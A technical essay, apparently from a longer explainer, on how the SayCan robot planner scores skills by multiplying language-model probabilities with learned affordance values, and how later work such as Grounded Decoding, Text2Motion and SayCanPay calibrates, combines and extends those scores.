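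Liang and colleagues tried this on the same make of kitchen robot that SayCan used. They gave the model functions for locating objects, driving, picking things up, putting them down and speaking. In one demonstration, a user pointed out the compost, recycling and landfill bins, then asked the robot to put a coke can and an apple in the right ones. The program could store each bin's position under its own name, whereas SayCan's skill list had no way to distinguish between the bins.

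The robot still could not wipe up a spill, because none of its functions presses a held object against a surface and moves it along. Another robot in the same paper can erase drawings from a whiteboard because the designers wrote an erase function, which makes contact with an eraser at a fixed location and then follows a series of points. The model can choose those points. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the available functions limit what the programs can do, and that their method assumes every instruction is feasible.

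Even within those limits, code is sometimes the worse choice. In a simulated test with new kinds of instruction, a planner using ordinary language succeeded 92% of the time at putting blocks in bowls of a different colour, while programs succeeded only 60% of the time. Programs did better on multi-step tasks, succeeding on 80% compared with the language planner's 64%. They also completed 62% of the tasks involving precise positions, which the language planner couldn't attempt.

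How many ready-made functions a robot needs depends on the job. *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (2026) reports an experiment on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated test of robot arms in altered scenes. With only five basic functions (move to a point, move by an offset, grasp, release and wait), the system completed 423 of 520 pick-and-place trials, compared with 415 with its full library. The planner used named skills for other work, such as opening drawers, pushing objects and turning knobs. Fetching and carrying, which make up nearly everything SayCan's robot did, may need the fewest ready-made functions.

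Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, tested the role of the library more directly. They had 12 models write programs for seven simulated tasks, including wiping up a spill, and varied how much of the work human-written functions did. Average success fell as they replaced those functions with more basic ones. Seven of the paper's authors wrote their own programs with the basic functions and reached 88.5% success, which no model matched in a single attempt. When models could revise their programs after reading a description of what had changed in the scene, they could do as well with the basic functions as with the ready-made ones. The models therefore depended on designers' functions partly because they had only one try.

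Some recent systems also extend their own libraries. Li and colleagues describe ASPIRE, in which a coding agent examines images from a failed attempt, repairs its program and stores the repair for use in other tasks. Detailed feedback and the growing library together raised its success rate on LIBERO-PRO from 14% to 62%. *CHASE* (2026) describes a robot that starts with an incomplete skill library and learns a new skill when a task needs one it lacks. Each new skill must pass a separate test before it joins the library, and the researchers freeze the library while they evaluate the robot in deployment.

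## How the robot's chance of success is estimated

Even a skill that qualified for the robot's list won't work from everywhere in the kitchen. SayCan's affordance score takes its name from Gibson's term "affordance", which describes a relation between an animal and its surroundings. A knee-high ledge, for example, affords sitting to an adult and climbing to a toddler. Gibson also held that animals perceive affordances directly, without first identifying an object and working out its uses. In his account, affordances can be bad for the animal as well as good, since a cliff edge affords falling.

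SayCan keeps the relation between robot and environment but reduces it to a single number. A robot with a wider gripper would need different numbers in the same kitchen. SayCan drops other parts of Gibson's idea. For instance, a can affords rolling, but the planner has no score for that because nobody listed rolling as a skill. SayCan partly keeps direct perception, because for some skills a network computes the number from the camera image without naming any objects. *Affordance as general value function* (Graves, Günther and Luo, 2020) makes a general case for this reading, treating an affordance as a prediction of how well things will go if an agent follows a particular policy, which is what a value function estimates.

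### Why the value is a probability

The value of a state *s* under a policy π is the total reward the policy can expect to collect from there:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

Here *r_t* is the reward at step *t*, *T* is the last step, and γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that shrinks rewards arriving later. SayCan gives its only reward, 1 or 0, at the end of a skill. If γ is 1, the sum can only be 1 or 0, so its average is

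$$V^{\pi}(s) = 1 \cdot P(\text{success} \mid s) + 0 \cdot P(\text{failure} \mid s) = P(\text{success} \mid s)$$

The value equals the chance of success only when there is no discount. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, a grasp that is certain to succeed on the fourteenth step has a value of 0.95¹³, or about 0.51, and a slower grasp has a lower value even if it is just as reliable. Ahn and colleagues claim the equality only for the undiscounted case, though the general training formula in their paper includes γ.

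*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, reaches the same equality by treating a whole skill as one decision with a reward of 1 or 0, which removes time from the calculation. In simulated tests on two multi-step tasks, the success Agia predicted from such values was close to what the robot achieved. This is encouraging for the approach, but Agia's networks received the exact positions of the objects, while SayCan's had to work from camera images.

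### How the network learns it

The network learns a Q-function, *Q(s, a)*, which estimates the expected reward if the robot takes action *a* now and carries on from there. Ahn and colleagues trained it by temporal-difference learning, in which each estimate moves towards the estimate one step later. For a recorded step from *s* to *s′*, the target is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Suppose the network gives 0.4 to lowering the gripper towards a can, and the best action from the lower position has a value of 0.7. The robot hasn't succeeded yet, so *r* is 0. Without discounting, the target is therefore 0.7, and training raises the 0.4 towards it. At the last step, the target is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. Over many attempts, the outcomes of grasps come to affect the values of the actions that begin them.

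SayCan's training follows *MT-Opt* (2021), a method for learning many robot tasks with one shared Q-function. Because the training target takes the maximum over actions, the Q-function describes the best behaviour the network can find, which may be better than the behaviour that produced the data.

Ahn and colleagues ran this training in a simulated copy of the kitchen. A program called RetinaGAN made the simulated camera images look more realistic while keeping the objects' general structure. Demonstrations in the simulator supplied the first successes, and the policy then trained on its own attempts there. Training took about 100 hours on 16 specialised chips, with 3,000 processors collecting attempts and another 3,000 computing targets. RetinaGAN changes only how the simulation looks, so it can't correct errors in the simulated physics, such as a can that is too light or a bag that doesn't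 crumple.

Three people read the skill description and watched a video of each attempt by a real robot. The attempt received a reward of 1 if at least two of them agreed that the robot had performed the described skill.

Two details of the training affect whether the network's output can be read as a probability. The first is the loss, which for an estimate *q* and a target *y* has the form −*y* log *q* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *q*). If seven in ten attempts from the same position succeed, the average loss is lowest at *q* = 0.7, which matches the success rate. The second is that Ahn and colleagues adjusted how often each past attempt was used in training, so that about half the training data for each skill would be successes. This can distort the estimate. If an awkward grasp works one time in ten, but the network is trained on as many successes as failures from that position, it will learn 0.5.

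### The formula for each kind of skill

When the planner needs a score for picking something up, it searches for the action with the highest Q-value in the current state and takes that as the raw value *v*. The search tries a batch of actions, concentrates on the best of them and repeats. Ahn and colleagues found that the raw values needed adjusting before they could serve as probabilities, which they put down to artifacts of training and implementation. They noticed that *v* tended to sit at one level when a pick was impossible and at a higher one when it succeeded, so they stretched the range between the two:

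$$p_{\text{pick}} = \text{clamp}\left(\frac{v - 0.2}{0.5 - 0.2},\; 0,\; 1\right)$$

"Clamp" means that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1. The constants 0.2 and 0.5 were set empirically. In the last column below, the language score is assumed to be 0.9, meaning that the language model strongly favours the skill.

| Raw value *v* | Affordance score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
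| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.90 |

If the raw value *v* is 0.2 or below, the feasibility score is zero. The planner multiplies this by the language score, so it can't choose the skill, however high the language score is. At 0.5 and above, the planner treats success as certain, so a can with a raw value of 0.5 and one with 0.8 get the same feasibility score and differ only in their language scores. Between 0.2 and 0.5, the formula magnifies errors, since an error of 0.1 in *v* changes the feasibility score by about 0.33.

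The rule's constants make more sense if the raw value *v* is systematically too low. If *v* were a true probability, the rule would reject a grasp that works one time in five and treat one that works half the time as certain to succeed. Discounting is one possible reason for low values, since it reduced a certain success to 0.51 in the example above.

For going to a place or finding an object, the paper prints this formula:

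$$p_{\text{go to}} = \text{clamp}\left(\frac{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}},\; 0,\; 1\right), \quad d_{\max} = 100,\; d_{\min} = 0$$

As printed, the formula omits the robot's distance *d* from the place, so the score is always 1. The text describes a score based on distance in metres, so the numerator was almost certainly meant to be *d*_max − *d*, which makes the score 1 − *d*/100. A table 2 metres away then gets 0.98 and a counter 8 metres away gets 0.92. The robot would choose the table unless the language model rated the counter at least about 7% higher, so distance has little effect unless the two language scores are close.

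Even the corrected formula doesn't measure whether the trip will succeed, since it doesn't account for obstacles such as a chair in the way. "Find an apple" sends the robot to a stored coordinate, and its score stays the same even if the apple is no longer there. The score is also highest for the place where the robot already is, so it favors a trip the robot has just finished. Ahn and colleagues dealt with this by adding a separate rule that stops the planner from choosing a skill the robot has already completed.

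Ahn and colleagues justify the fixed score of 1.0 for putting an object down by noting that the language model already places "put down" after "pick up". In the same appendix, they also say that the score for placing depends on the state of the gripper, which doesn't match the constant. With a constant of 1.0, whether the robot can physically put an object down is left to the language model, which has only text as input. The hand-set constant for "done" isn't an estimate of success either.

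That leaves picking as the only kind of skill in the main experiments with a learned score. In the five-step plan for fetching an apple, "pick up the apple" is the only chosen skill with one. At the other steps, learned scores still keep the planner from choosing impossible grasps. But the robot has learned from experience to estimate its chance of success for only about 15 of the roughly 50 skills on the list.

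The simplified tabletop version that Google released has a policy without a learned value function, so Ahn and colleagues used an object detector, ViLD, to supply the affordances. ViLD can detect that a blue block is on the table, but not whether the arm will succeed in lifting it.

### One policy scores and another one acts

For picking, the score and the movements come from different policies. The arm follows a policy trained by imitation. Its training data included 68,000 demonstrations in which people steered the robots with virtual-reality controllers, and 12,000 successful attempts the robots had made on their own. The score comes from the Q-function that Ahn and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator. They used the imitation policy to move the arm because it succeeded more often.

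The imitation policy couldn't simply provide the success score as well. *CalVLA* (2026), a study of confidence in robot policies, explains that copying demonstrated actions doesn't explicitly teach a network whether its behaviour will succeed. A robot trained this way can keep moving confidently after its gripper has missed.

Because of this mismatch, SayCan estimates the chances of a different policy from the one that moves the arm. Suppose a can stands close to a wall. The human operators often demonstrated this grasp, so the imitation policy succeeds eight times in ten, but the simulated policy never learned it well and the raw value is 0.1. The planner then rules out a grasp that would usually have worked. The opposite error can also occur. If the simulated policy has learned to pinch a bag of chips in a way that works only on simulated bags, the raw value may be 0.6 and the affordance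 score 1, even though the real arm fumbles the bag most of the time.

This matters under Graves and colleagues' definition because they define an affordance relative to a policy. The practical damage was probably limited, though. A large part of estimating whether a pick will succeed is detecting whether the object is in front of the gripper, and no policy can grasp an absent object. The two policies are more likely to differ in how well they handle awkward grasps. The constants 0.2 and 0.5 could compensate if the imitation policy were better by the same amount everywhere, but they are the same for every object, so they can't correct an error that affects only bags.

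Agia describes a more direct remedy, called policy evaluation. Designers can run a policy, however they trained it, and fit a Q-function to its results. Ahn and colleagues had some of the data for this. Their robots had made 276,000 attempts under learned policies, from which the team kept only the successes for imitation. The failures would have helped show what the robots couldn't do, although many presumably came from earlier, weaker policies.

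### High scores that turn out wrong

Ahn and colleagues attribute 35% of SayCan's planning errors, or about six of the 101 instructions, to the affordance scores. The problem was most visible in the 11 instructions that depended on where the robot was or what it was holding. SayCan planned seven of these correctly and failed on the others, generally because the affordance scores were wrong for the situation.

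An affordance error can also make the robot fail when the written plan is correct. SayCan estimates a skill's chance of success before the skill starts and has no separate check afterwards. Suppose the affordance score for picking up the apple is 1, but the gripper misses it. SayCan still records the step as taken, so the language model now favours "bring it to you", which has an affordance score close to 1 because the user is nearby, and then "put down the apple", which always has a score of 1.0. The robot can therefore finish every step of the plan without delivering an apple. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't easily react when a skill fails despite a high score.

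Unfamiliar surroundings make such failures more likely. The robots had trained in the replica kitchen. When the team moved them to the real one, the planning success rate fell only from 84% to 81%, but the execution success rate fell from 74% to 60%, so correct plans failed more often there. These results don't prove that the scores were too high in the real kitchen, because the score for a grasp can fall without changing which skill the planner chooses.

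Agia gives a more specific reason for distrust. A Q-function can return a spuriously high value for a situation unlike anything in its training, such as placing a dish when no dish is in the gripper. He criticises SayCan for ignoring this uncertainty. His own planner trains several Q-functions for each skill and rejects the skill if they disagree too much:

$$\text{reject if} \quad \text{Var}_i\left[Q_i(s, a)\right] \geq \epsilon$$

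Suppose three networks give a familiar grasp 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, and an unfamiliar one 0.99, 0.81 and 0.60. Both average 0.80, but the variance is almost a hundred times greater for the unfamiliar grasp. SayCan has one network, so it couldn't tell the cases apart. In a simulated packing task, Agia added objects that were stacked, tipped over or behind the robot's base, all situations absent from the skills' training. Discarding the most uncertain plans, as measured by a related method, improved success considerably. In another task without such situations, it slightly lowered a success rate of 97%, presumably because some of the discarded plans would have worked. Comparing networks also can't reveal an error that they all share.

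### Checking the number against what happens

"Calibration" has a stricter meaning in statistics than the stretching that SayCan applies to its pick values. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) defines it for robots that use a single network to turn images and an instruction into movements. Where *C* is the reported confidence and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a calibrated robot satisfies

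$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c$$

for every *c* between 0 and 1. Among all the attempts with a confidence of 80%, four in five should succeed. To test SayCan in this way, someone would gather all the grasps with an affordance score near 0.5 and count how many worked. Choosing 0.2 and 0.5 by looking at typical values for failure and success doesn't guarantee the right answer in between.

One of the remedies in that paper is a version of Platt scaling, which passes a raw confidence *x* through an S-shaped curve:

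$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ax + b)}}$$

The constants *a* and *b* come from fitting the curve to attempts with known outcomes. SayCan's formula also has two constants, but Platt scaling differs in that its curve never quite reaches 0 or 1, so a very strong preference from the language model could still outweigh a poor estimate of feasibility. The choice of curve therefore determines whether the feasibility score can rule out an action regardless of the language score.

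*CalVLA* distinguishes calibration from discrimination, which is the ability to rank attempts that will succeed above those that will fail. Good ranking would be enough if SayCan only chose among cans to pick up, but it also compares picking with driving. Suppose "pick up the apple" has a language score of 0.5 and an affordance score of 0.8, for a product of 0.40. "Find an apple" has a language score of 0.3 and an affordance score of 0.98, for a product of 0.294, so the robot picks up the apple. Halving every pick's affordance score would leave the picks in the same order, but the product for "pick up the apple" would drop to 0.20, and the robot would drive off to look for an apple that was already in front of it.

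Some tests check only the ranking. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) measures a policy's uncertainty from its first view of the scene, then runs the policy repeatedly and records how often it succeeds. If the success rate falls steadily as uncertainty rises, the rank correlation between them is −1. The paper applies the same check when only the wording of the command changes. A similar test would have suited SayCan's pick values, which are also estimated before the movement begins.

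An estimate made at the start can miss problems that appear later, so *VLAConf* (2026) updates the probability of success while the robot is moving. It learns from successful demonstrations what normal progress looks like at each phase, then uses a small set of completed attempts, including failures, to convert departures from that pattern into a probability by Platt scaling. Agia's monitor, Sentinel, needs only successful attempts and a description of the task. It works with policies that repeatedly predict a short run of movements, carry out the first few and predict again. Successive predictions overlap in time, and large changes between them indicate erratic behaviour. A stalled robot's predictions may still be consistent, so a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, also checks the video for lack of progress. The two checks together caught over 97% of failures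 in Agia's simulated and real tests. With a similar monitor, SayCan could have detected the empty gripper before going on to the delivery.

All of these methods depend on the attempts that supply their data. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) reports that success can depend heavily on starting positions. On CALVIN, a simulated test in which a robot carries out five instructions in a row, a policy called X-VLA completed 709 of 1,000 sequences with the usual starting poses and 459 with newly drawn ones. Two other policies also did worse. On a different test, where the new starting positions came from the same generator as the old ones, success hardly changed. A score fitted to the usual CALVIN poses could therefore be accurate for those poses and far too optimistic for the new ones. The same caution applies to constants a team sets in a replica kitchen.

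### What counts as having succeeded

Even a perfectly calibrated score depends on somebody's definition of success. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, build this into the definition of an affordance. They begin with an intent, meaning the result that an action is supposed to bring about. An action *o* is an affordance in state *s* if what would happen is close enough to what was intended:

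$$d\big(P_{\text{intended}}(\tau \mid s, o),\; P_{\text{true}}(\tau \mid s, o)\big) \leq \zeta$$

Here τ is a course of events, *d* measures the difference between two probability distributions over such courses, and ζ is the tolerance. If a robot's hand is next to a block and the pick-up action leaves the block in its gripper, the action is an affordance. If the robot is across the room, the same action closes the gripper on nothing, so it isn't an affordance. A designer has to choose the intended result, the measure *d* and the tolerance before anyone can determine what the robot can do.

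In SayCan, the designers and raters decided what counted as success. If the gripper lifted an open can and spilled some of it, the raters had to judge whether the robot had succeeded at "pick up the coke can". A stricter standard would have lowered the feasibility score, even with the same robot and kitchen. The team did apply a stricter standard to the training data for the imitation policy. They excluded attempts in which the robot hit its surroundings or disturbed irrelevant objects, even if it had completed the skill.

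Khetarpal and colleagues also tested how wrong judgements about affordances affect planning. In a simulated task of stacking three blocks, they gave a planner a perfect simulator of its actions' results and varied only the accuracy of its list of possible actions. With a limited number of simulations, errors in that list led to catastrophic failures. If the list leaves out a necessary action, the planner can search forever without finding a solution. They address this by giving every excluded action a small probability. SayCan's pick formula doesn't do this, so a necessary grasp stays excluded as long as its raw value is at or below 0.2.

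Success is also defined for each skill separately, without regard to the steps that follow. In one of Agia's examples, a robot has to pick up a hook and use it to pull a distant block within reach. The robot can grip the hook firmly, which earns the full reward for picking it up, but hold it in a way that leaves the block out of reach. A high score for "pick up the hook" would still be correct, because that skill's definition of success doesn't include reaching the block.

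## Multiplying the two scores: what the rule assumes and what other rules would choose

Even when the affordance score for picking up the hook is accurate, whether the robot picks it up also depends on how the planner combines that score with the language score. SayCan multiplies the two. Multiplying requires assumptions about what a step is worth, though it seems the natural way to combine two probabilities. Other rules would choose a different step from the same two scores.

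### Where the product comes from

Ahn and colleagues are after the probability that a skill makes progress on the user's instruction. They assume that a skill that succeeds makes progress with a probability equal to its language score, which they read as its chance of being the right skill. They also assume that a skill that fails makes no progress. With *L* for the language score and *A* for the affordance score, the chance of progress is

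$$P(\text{progress}) = A \cdot L + (1 - A) \cdot 0 = A \cdot L$$

If a useful step is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, the product is also the expected value of taking the step. Ahn and colleagues claim only that the chance of progress is proportional to the product. That is enough to choose a skill, because multiplying every skill's score by the same constant doesn't change their order.

Reading the language score *L* as the chance that a skill is the right one works best when exactly one skill is right. If two skills are equally good first steps, the model splits its probability between them, so each might score about 0.5 even though both are certain to make progress.

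### One pair of scores and several choices

Suppose a user asks for something crunchy, and the robot can pick up either a bag of chips slumped in a corner (step A) or an apple in the open (step B). In this invented example, step A has a language score of 0.30 and an affordance score of 0.40, and step B has scores of 0.15 and 0.95.

| Rule | Chips (A) | Apple (B) | Robot picks up |
|---|---|---|---|
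| Language score × affordance score | 0.120 | 0.1425 | Apple |
| Drop skills with affordance below 0.3, then take the highest language score | 0.30 | 0.15 | Chips |
| Language score squared × affordance score | 0.036 | 0.021 | Chips |
| Per-token average of the language score × affordance score (four tokens each) | 0.296 | 0.591 | Apple |

Every row has the same language model, value function, kitchen and request, so the user gets a different snack only because the designers' rule for combining the scores changes.

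The constants in each rule also affect which skill is chosen. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 would exclude the chips and leave the apple. Squaring the language score puts the chips ahead, but so would any exponent above about 1.25. SayCan's exponent of 1 amounts to treating the language score as an accurate probability. A larger exponent would be a reasonable correction if the model's scores were not extreme enough, and a smaller one would be if they were too extreme. Averaging over tokens, one of the repairs for long skill descriptions, is equivalent to using an exponent of ¼ for a four-token description, which shrinks the differences between language scores and gives feasibility more influence.

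Which snack is the better choice depends partly on whether the robot can detect a missed grasp and try again. If it could, with the same chance of success each time, it would get the bag after 2.5 attempts on average. The low affordance score would then mean little more than a delay, so the robot should favour the more suitable snack. SayCan has no separate check after a skill finishes, so it usually gets one attempt, and weighing the chance of success heavily makes more sense.

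When SayCan's clamp sets a skill's affordance score to 0, that skill is ruled out. Above 0, the score can only change how the skills are ranked. A skill with a lower language score ranks above another if its affordance score is higher by a larger factor. The apple's affordance score is 2.375 times that of the chips, while the chips' language score is only twice that of the apple, so the apple ranks above the chips.

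This kind of reordering matters most when the user has left the choice open. If the user had asked for chips by name, the language model might have scored them hundreds of times higher than the apple, and only a feasibility score at or near zero for the chips would have changed the result. With "bring me a snack", several foods get similar language scores, so the one that is easiest to grip can win. The user may assume the robot chose the apple because it was the better snack, when the choice depended largely on what the gripper could pick up easily.

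The rule also sets no minimum for the product. If every sensible grasp has an affordance score at or near zero, the robot performs whichever remaining skill has the highest product, however small, unless "done" scores higher. If the rule required a minimum language score, the robot would stop or ask for help when no feasible skill met it.

### Mistakes, harm and later steps

Under Ahn and colleagues' interpretation, a language score of 0.15 means that the apple has an 85% chance of being the wrong step. A robot that chooses the apple therefore has a 0.95 × 0.85, or 81%, chance of successfully carrying out a wrong step. For the chips, the chance is 28%. The product ignores this difference because it gives no value to either a wrong step carried out well or a missed grasp.

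A fuller rule would give each kind of mistake its own cost:

$$\text{value} = A L \;-\; A(1 - L)\, c_{\text{wrong}} \;-\; (1 - A)\, c_{\text{fail}}$$

SayCan's rule is the special case with no penalty for fetching the wrong object or for a failed attempt. If fetching the wrong object carries a penalty of even 0.05, as a fraction of what a useful step is worth, the apple's value falls to 0.102 and the chips' to 0.106, so the chips score higher. If only failed attempts carry that penalty, the apple stays ahead, at 0.140 to 0.090. Someone therefore has to decide which mistakes are worse. Crushing a bag of chips and smashing a bottle would need different penalties, even though both are failed grasps.

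Plain SayCan has no term for harm either. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a user who says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If the robot can lift both, both get high affordance scores, because a damaged microwave doesn't count as a failure of the skill. Only a low language score for the metal bowl could keep the robot from choosing it. That score is a weak safeguard because it also depends on how common the phrase is and how the designers worded the skill description.

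SayCan's rule also ignores how much effort the later steps will take. It gives a useful step a value of 1 whether the robot then has one step left or twenty, and whether or not that step makes the next one harder. A language model may partly make up for this, because people tend to write plans in a sensible order, but the affordance score can't, because it covers only the current skill.

### A second derivation of the product

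Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, reach a similar product by another route. (Huang also led the earlier VirtualHome work on matching written steps to a list.) They look for the command *w* that is most probable given both the instruction *i* and the state *s* of the robot and its surroundings. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(w \mid i, s) = \frac{p(i, s \mid w)\; p(w)}{p(i, s)}$$

If the instruction and the state are independent once the command is known, *p(i, s | w)* splits into *p(i | w)* times *p(s | w)*. Applying Bayes' rule again to each of these gives

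$$p(w \mid i, s) = \frac{p(w \mid i)\; p(w \mid s)}{p(w)} \cdot \frac{p(i)\; p(s)}{p(i, s)}$$

If the instruction and the state are also independent of each other, the right-hand fraction is 1. And if every command is equally likely before anyone knows the instruction or the state, *p(w)* is a constant and drops out:

$$p(w \mid i, s) \;\propto\; p(w \mid i)\; p(w \mid s)$$

None of these three assumptions holds in a kitchen, but the consequences differ. The instruction and the state aren't independent, because people ask for a sponge when something has spilled and for an apple when they can see apples. This dependence can't affect the order of the commands, because the instruction and the state are already fixed when the robot chooses, which makes the right-hand fraction the same for every command.

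Independence given the command is a bigger problem. Suppose the right next command is "bring it to you". The gripper must then be holding whatever the user asked for, but under this assumption the request and the held object are unrelated once the command is known. In SayCan, neither score compares the two, so if the user asked for an apple, the command gets the same product of scores whether the robot is holding the apple or has picked up a sponge by mistake.

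The last assumption, that all commands are equally likely beforehand, is also false, since "bring it to you" suits far more requests than "pick up the apple". Without that assumption, the formula keeps the ratio *p(w | i) / p(w)*, which is essentially the correction for common phrases that Holtzman and colleagues proposed for multiple-choice tests. If *p(w)* is dropped, a common command is favoured twice, because both factors are higher for common commands. Suppose "bring it to you" has a prior probability of 0.20, a probability of 0.30 given the request and 0.40 given the scene, while "pick up the apple" has 0.02, 0.20 and 0.10. The plain product favours bringing, by 0.12 to 0.02, but dividing by the prior probability favours picking up, by 1.0 to 0.6.

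The two derivations also give the second factor different meanings. For Ahn and colleagues, it has to be the probability that the skill succeeds. In Grounded Decoding, it is *p(w | s)*, the probability of a command given the state, which Huang and colleagues replace with a "grounding function" that can express feasibility, safety, cost or a user's preferences. This substitution is less rigorous mathematically, but it lets designers include a term for harm.

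### Combining the scores word by word

SayCan scores complete sentences from a list. Grounded Decoding, the method named in the paper's title, lets the language model write a command but applies the grounding function after every token:

$$w_n = \arg\max_{w} \; p_{\text{LM}}(w \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{n-1}, i) \cdot p_{\text{G}}(w_1, \ldots, w_{n-1}, w \mid s)$$

Suppose the text so far is "pick up the", and the language model gives "red" 0.6 and "yellow" 0.3. If the only red block is under another block, the grounding function might give "red" 0.1 and "yellow" 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the program writes "yellow" and moves on to the next word. When it writes a full stop or another token that ends the command, a separate policy carries out the command.

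The grounding function has to score unfinished commands for this to work. Huang and colleagues explain that "pick up" should score highly if the robot can pick up anything, and that the score should single out the feasible objects only when the object's name is added. A greedy program, which keeps only the best token at each step, may therefore choose "pick up" because some block is free, even if no free block suits the request. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several unfinished commands and comparing them after more tokens have been added.

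Huang and colleagues compared both versions with SayCan's method of scoring every option:

| Method | Success rate | Tokens processed, relative to greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded Decoding, greedy | 50% | 1 |
| Grounded Decoding, beam search | 60% | 4.3 |
| SayCan | 64% | 113.7 |

SayCan had the highest success rate, so the argument for working word by word is that it uses fewer tokens. Beam search came within four points of SayCan with about a twenty-sixth of the tokens. SayCan has to score every possible command, so the saving would be smaller with a short skill list.

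Huang and colleagues wrote two of the grounding functions by hand for a set of simulated packing tasks. Their safety function gives a command a score near 0 if it contains the word "red" or "knife", because they declared red boxes and knives hazardous. Their preference function gives 0.5 to commands that name either of two preferred objects, chosen at random, and 0.1 to all others. Both numbers are then rescaled. The program multiplies the safety and preference scores by a feasibility score from CLIPort, the policy that moves the arm.

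The safety function is almost a veto. The preference function changes the ranking, and a preferred object wins unless the product of the language and feasibility scores is more than five times as high for another object. Both functions depend entirely on the wording of the command. The safety check would pass a command to pick up the scissors, or one that called a knife a blade.

In these packing tasks, a planner using only the language model succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 79% for greedy Grounded Decoding. The language model had no information about the safety rule or the preferences, which Huang and colleagues enforced only during evaluation, so the robot left the knife alone because of a line of code. The gains were smaller in tasks where feasibility was the only grounding function. Success at arranging blocks and bowls in familiar tasks, for example, rose from 35% to 60%.

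Adding a factor doesn't always help. When the task was to put blocks in bowls of a different colour, greedy decoding with the added factor succeeded in 30% of trials and the language model alone in 45%. Each method had only 20 trials, so the difference is three trials.

Grounded Decoding's results on a real kitchen robot are harder to credit to the word-by-word rule, because this version still chose its steps with SayCan's scoring. The difference came before the scoring, when a language model wrote a sentence such as "I will bring the [kettle chips]". For the words in square brackets, an object detector's scores counted alongside the model's own, so that the sentence would name something the robot could see. For requests that didn't name the object, such as "bring me a fruit", Grounded Decoding planned 58% correctly and executed 44% successfully, compared with 33% and 25% for SayCan. For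 requests that named everything, both methods planned 85% correctly and executed 57% successfully.

The 25-point improvement therefore mostly shows the benefit of settling on a visible object before planning the steps. The detector can detect chips on the counter but can't determine whether the robot can grasp them. Some of the gain may also come from writing an interpretation of the request, as in Google's online demonstration of SayCan. The comparison can't rule this out because it didn't include a version with the written sentence and no detector. One request was for a soda that wasn't coke and a fruit. The written sentence named a pepsi and an apple, so the step-by-step scoring no longer had to deal with the negation.

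### Looking beyond the next step

Grounded Decoding still chooses one command at a time. Lin, Agia and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Motion*, keep the product but apply it to a whole sequence of skills. They want a plan that suits the instruction and whose every step succeeds, and its probability is roughly

$$p(\text{plan} \mid i, s_1) \cdot \prod_{t=1}^{H} Q_t(s_t, a_t)$$

Here *H* is the number of steps, and *Q_t* estimates the chance that step *t* succeeds from state *s_t* with movement details *a_t*, such as where to grip an object. The robot can observe only the starting state *s*₁, so learned models predict the others. The program adjusts all the movement details together to maximize the product. In the hook example, it finds a grip that leaves the distant block within reach, even if another grip would make the first step slightly more likely to succeed.

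Agia explains why the feasibility scores should be multiplied along the sequence rather than added. In a ten-step plan, nine scores of 1 and one score of 0 add up to 9, and so do ten scores of 0.9. The first plan is certain to fail, while the second has about a 35% chance of working. Multiplying assumes that the success of each step depends only on the state and the movement at that step, so the predicted states have to be good.

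Text2Motion, by Lin and colleagues, searches for plans in two ways. In its greedy search, the language model proposes several next skills, and the program multiplies each one's language score by its feasibility, much as SayCan does. But the program calculates feasibility from the predicted state and can still revise the grip chosen for an earlier step, because the robot hasn't moved yet. In the other method, called shooting, the language model writes several complete plans. The program discards those that don't reach the goal or that rely on unfamiliar situations, then picks the plan with the highest chance of success, without using the language model's probabilities. Text2Motion tries shooting first and takes one greedy step whenever shooting fails.

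On six simulated tabletop tasks, each with ten object arrangements, Text2Motion succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 13% for earlier language-based planners. The paper's variant of SayCan, which scored only the skills that the language model had proposed, succeeded at most 20% of the time on any task, even though it completed between 50% and 80% of the subgoals. It typically made progress early on, then was hindered by an earlier bad grip or a box left in the way.

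Giving the language model more information didn't fix this. A variant of Inner Monologue, a successor to SayCan that gives the language model feedback in words, did about as well as the SayCan variant, even though its language model was given a description of every new state. Both variants could also choose again after a failed step, while Text2Motion had to keep its original list of steps. The language scores also tended to favour recently mentioned skills, which could get the robot stuck repeating them.

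These tasks were designed to contain dependencies between steps, so the gap is weak evidence about fetching an apple in SayCan's kitchen, where one good grip is usually as useful as another. Text2Motion also needs the objects and their positions as input from the start. The greedy search is the most informative comparison because it also multiplies a language score by a feasibility score. On the three tasks where the description of the scene didn't reveal which skills were possible, it found plans over 90% of the time and solved 40% to 60% of the trials. Shooting solved 10% of the trials on one task and none on the other two. If the text didn't say that a box was out of reach, the language model had no information showing that the plan needed the hook, and checking feasibility afterwards could only reject its plans. The greedy search checked feasibility at every step, so the feasibility scores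 could lead it to choose the hook.

Looking ahead can also save steps. *SayCanPay* (Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt) multiplies SayCan's two factors by a third, an estimate of how much closer a step brings the plan to its end. In one example, a simulated agent must fetch a box from behind a locked door, and a green ball is blocking the door. Picking up the key and picking up the ball are equally feasible. With only the two SayCan factors, the agent takes the key, has to drop it to move the ball, then picks it up again, and the plan takes nine steps. With the payoff estimate, the agent picks up the ball first, and the plan takes seven.

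Hazra and colleagues train the payoff estimate on plans from an expert planning program. The last step of an expert plan has a payoff of 1, the step before it δ, the one before that δ², and so on, with δ between 0 and 1. Steps from unrelated plans have a payoff of 0. A high payoff therefore means that the plan is almost finished, and the estimate does not measure harm or what the user would value.

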